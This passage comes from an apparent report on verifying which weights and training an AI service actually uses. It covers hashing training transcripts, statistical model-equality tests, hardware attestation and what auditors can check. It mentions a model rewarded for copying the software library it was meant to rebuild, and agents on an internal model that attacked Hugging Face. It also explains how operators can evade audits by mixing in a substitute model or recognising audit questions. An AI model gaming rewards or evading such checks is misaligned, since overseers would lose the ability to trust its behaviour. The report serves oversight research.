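Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a proof would require the developer to commit to the random numbers used to generate each attempt, so that the same weights and task always produce the same text. The developer would also have to commit to the scoring method. A fixed scoring rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, can go into the record. If another AI model gives the score, the verifier also needs a training record for that model.

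The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where fixed rules work well for scoring. Safety training is much harder to cover because its scores often come from people or other AI models. A proof can show that a rater's score was used in training, but not that the rater was right. Agents add another problem because their actions depend on what their tools return, and a website or program may respond differently if the attempt is repeated later. The developer would have to save every response too.

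The record has to include the scoring, because in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment the scoring mattered more than the conversations. But even a complete list of tasks and scoring rules can miss the most important fact. An OpenAI model earned a reward for copying the software library it was meant to recreate. The task and the scoring rule would both have looked harmless in a record, and only the transcript of the attempt showed that OpenAI was rewarding the model for crossing a boundary.

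Saving and hashing transcripts is much easier than proving how the model produced them. If a developer kept the unalterable records that OpenAI's September guidelines call for, and published their hashes during training, it couldn't later remove an embarrassing transcript without leaving a gap. A verifier would still need permission to read the transcripts and a way to find the few that matter among very many.

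## Whether outsiders can tell which model is running

Even perfect evidence about a model's training and behaviour applies only to one set of weights. A customer of a hosted service sees only the text that comes back, and the operator decides which weights produce it. The operator may have updated the model since the tests, loaded the wrong version by mistake, or switched to a cheaper one. If a verified model is to get lighter security, someone has to check that it is the model running.

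### Product names and weights

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use, while direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted people and organisations. They differ in their system safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all Fable 5.1 traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic relaxes some safeguards of this kind for Mythos 5.1.

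The same document says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards" and elsewhere that it has more permissive ones. Neither description can mean that the model lacks safety training, because in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also has a separate helpful-only version. It gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both, so anyone reading the evaluators' results needs to know which version they tested.

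A product name doesn't always identify the weights either. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests to Fable 5.1 that the classifiers flag. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models. Anthropic says the classifiers fired so consistently in its hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. Mythos 5.1 also runs under a third name, Claude Security, a code-scanning product available to every Claude Enterprise customer.

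The difference between Astra's public and restricted versions is less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists as protections both training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and external measures such as monitoring. eWeek reports that the standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. A group of testers has wider access, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems.

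OpenAI could provide that wider access by giving testers a separately trained version, by giving them the same weights with the classifiers turned off, or by training the public model to accept more requests when a system prompt identifies the user as vetted. OpenAI's description fits all three, but only the separately trained version would require a verifier to run separate tests of the weights.

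OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* contains a clue about the previous generation. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Daybreak Blue form, with GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks. Sol did better within the standard 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Identical weights should perform about equally if no filter interferes, so GPT-5.6-Cyber has probably had additional training, though different prompts or settings could also explain the gap.

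### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can't inspect the weights on someone else's server, but can compare the service's answers with those from a known copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The test therefore checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

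In their main experiments, the test worked like this:

1. The auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and has both the service and the reference model continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor collects an average of ten continuations per passage from each source, or 250 from the service and 250 from the reference.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
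4. The auditor calculates the distance between the two sources:

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both sources run the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero. Suppose instead that, for a prompt with one-word answers, the reference model outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service outputs each half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

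Chance alone will produce some distance in a small sample. To allow for this, the auditor can repeatedly mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a distance as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models altered in known ways. Some had watermarks, which are slight biases in word choice that make the text recognisable later. Others were quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it detected the mildest quantization much less often. It detected every swap between entirely different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

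Their fine-tuning result is the most relevant to safety training. The test detected changes to a small Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. It did so even when the training data was computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. Prompts unrelated to safety might therefore reveal that an operator had quietly retrained a safety-tested model.

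In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services gave answers that didn't match those from the published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would have. A mismatch doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, since quantization or an error in how the service picks words can also cause one.

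### Mixing and evasion

An operator that wants to avoid detection can use the substitute for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from quantized copies. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag a service that used only the original model.

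Mixing works so well because the distance shrinks with the square of the substituted share. In the red and blue example, replacing every answer gives a distance of 0.18. Replacing a fifth of the answers gives 0.18 × 0.2², or 0.0072, which is hard to distinguish from random variation in a few hundred answers. If an operator sends one request in 1,000 to another model, an audit of 250 requests has a 78% chance of never reaching that model.

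An operator could also defeat any audit that uses a fixed, public list of questions by recognising those questions and sending only them to the genuine model. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable. Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three other models that they were Llama, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often.

Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor can detect small changes in the weights better from these probabilities than from text, but needs the reference weights to calculate the expected values. Many services don't report the probabilities, and Anthropic's didn't when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025.

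### Tests from 2026

Newer tests need about as many requests as Gao's but get more information from them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to pick a number, colour or other item from a short list, because models have strong and distinctive preferences among them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits and strings, and use a small trial to work out how many requests the audit needs. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge.

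*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. An honest operator's settings tend to raise or lower the likelihood of all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces a few very unlikely ones. The method corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

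| Test | Requests to the service | Reference | Reported success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Published weights or a trusted service | Detects the typical alteration 77.4% of the time | Misses partial substitution and very mild quantization |
| Zhang and colleagues | Set by the trial | A trusted service | Detects 30% substitution 85% of the time, for pairs of models that differ enough | Flags small technical differences between honest services |
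| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Published weights | Detects 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Can miss an earlier release of the same model |
| Miao and colleagues | 250, plus 5,000 for the reference | A trusted service | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models, with full substitution | Can flag the right model if the system prompt changes |

In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. API-TAIL never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A standard model and its helpful-only version may be at least as similar when they answer harmless questions, so API-TAIL may also be too weak to verify safety training.

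An auditor could add harmful requests, to which those two versions should respond very differently. This would work if the service had no filters, but Opus 4.8 would answer many of the harmful requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the auditor would learn little about the main model. A test with hacking questions should find that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ, while a test with random numbers should, if the settings are the same, find that they match. Both results would be correct, because the first test compares services and the second comes closer to comparing weights.

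More sensitive tests also raise more false suspicions. Zhang and colleagues' test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same model. They attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. Miao and colleagues found that larger changes in settings, such as giving the model a persona, made their test reject GPT-6 Sol every time, even though the service was still running it. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights have changed.

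Outright fraud is easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test and another method to unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's. The study warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the result covers only the samples tested.

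### Closed models have no public reference

An auditor checking a Llama service can download the weights from Meta and compare the service against them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of models such as Astra and Fable 5.1 secret, so auditors usually compare a reseller with the developer's own service. This shows whether the reseller is passing on what the developer provides. If the developer changes the model on its own servers, both sets of answers change and an auditor comparing them would not detect the change.

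As Gao and colleagues suggest, a customer can instead use old answers from the same service as the reference. If new answers differ, something has changed since the customer collected the old ones, but the difference doesn't show whether the developer retrained the model, replaced it or edited the system prompt.

Evaluators could provide a better reference by saving a few thousand answers to simple prompts while testing a model before release, then comparing them with answers from the public service. Miao and colleagues put the cost of collecting 5,000 reference answers at between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models they priced. The evaluator would have to keep some prompts secret so that the developer couldn't recognise them, and use the same system prompt and settings both times. This would be a cheap way to check for large changes after an evaluation, although it might miss a small amount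 of retraining.

### Attestation of the running model

Secure hardware can identify the loaded weights without relying on the model's answers. It uses the same kind of signed certificate as attestation of training, but the certificate describes the machine that answers requests. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas that NVIDIA supports on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. A typical check would go as follows:

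1. The operator starts the server in protected mode.
2. The system hashes the firmware, the serving software and the weights, and the hardware signs the hashes.
3. The customer's software verifies the signature using the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. The customer sends the request through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Customers can check the hash in the certificate without seeing the weights, so this can work for closed models. But someone trustworthy has to supply the expected hash. For example, an evaluator can publish the hash of the weights it tested, and customers can look for that hash in the certificate. A quantized copy would have a different hash, so the evaluator would have to test that copy too, or confirm how the developer made it.

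Someone also has to inspect the serving software. It could be written to load the approved weights, let the system hash them, and then forward requests to another model. Cai and colleagues therefore think the software needs to be open source, so that outsiders can read the code and confirm that its hash matches the one in the certificate.

In Cai and colleagues' test of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one H100 chip, the protection reduced total output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs. Frontier models run across many chips, so the slowdown could differ for them. The researchers saw adoption as the main obstacle, because operators have to install suitable hardware and agree to provide certificates.

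A certificate that covers only the weights would be identical for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A customer couldn't use it to check whether the classifiers were on or whether Opus 4.8 had answered the request. It also wouldn't cover the system prompt, even though Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

An operator could cover more of these parts in the certificate by running the classifiers and the software that chooses between models inside the protected area, and by having the system hash the prompt along with the weights. Tools are harder to cover because an agent may use websites and databases that the operator doesn't control. A certificate could show which tools the agent can call, but not what they will return or whether the agent will use them safely.

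Attestation also covers only the machine that produces the certificate. A developer could serve every customer from certified machines and still run a helpful-only copy for its staff on other machines. Even when a machine is certified, the customer has to trust the chip maker and the machine's physical security, as with attestation of training.

### What each party can check

The checks outsiders can make depend on where the model runs and who they are. A contracted auditor can see only what the contract allows, and a regulator can see only what the law lets it demand.

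| | Customer | Contracted auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Compare answers with a reference, and check a certificate if the operator offers one | Hash the weights on the servers, and inspect the prompts, classifiers and rules for choosing a model | Carry out the auditor's checks if it has the legal power, without needing the operator's agreement |
| Internal model | Nothing directly | Compare records of the weights each job loaded with the machines themselves | Read the developer's reports, and inspect the records and machines if the law allows |
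| Downloaded open-weight model | Hash every file, and run any test | Hash the files, and check which ones a client has installed | Check the published files, but not private copies it doesn't know about |

An auditor with access to the servers can identify a hosted model much more reliably than a customer can. Hashing the weights takes minutes and reveals nothing about their contents, so an evaluator that is not allowed to see a model's architecture, such as METR at Anthropic, could still confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. The auditor should choose which machines to check and when, without warning, since an operator could prepare a server for a scheduled visit. The auditor also needs to see how the service routes requests, because a server with the right weights may be handling only some of them.

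Internal models are the hardest for outsiders to identify, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one. Outsiders have no public service to query, and staff may switch between several versions in a day. An auditor would need a log that nobody can alter, recording the hash of the weights loaded for every job. The auditor would also need a list of all the company's machines, since the relevant model could be running on one that the log doesn't cover. The largest developers send California reports on internal risk, but they write those reports themselves, so the reports can't replace such a log.

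A customer who downloads an open-weight model can check it most thoroughly. If the hash of every file, including any adapter, matches the publisher's, the customer has the released version. The publisher's hashes have to come from a reliable source, and few publishers on Hugging Face sign their uploads. The customer also controls the system prompt and filters, and can test the model as often as needed. If the customer then pays another company to host the model, they can no longer be certain which version is running, but they can still use the published weights as a reference for a test such as API-TAIL.
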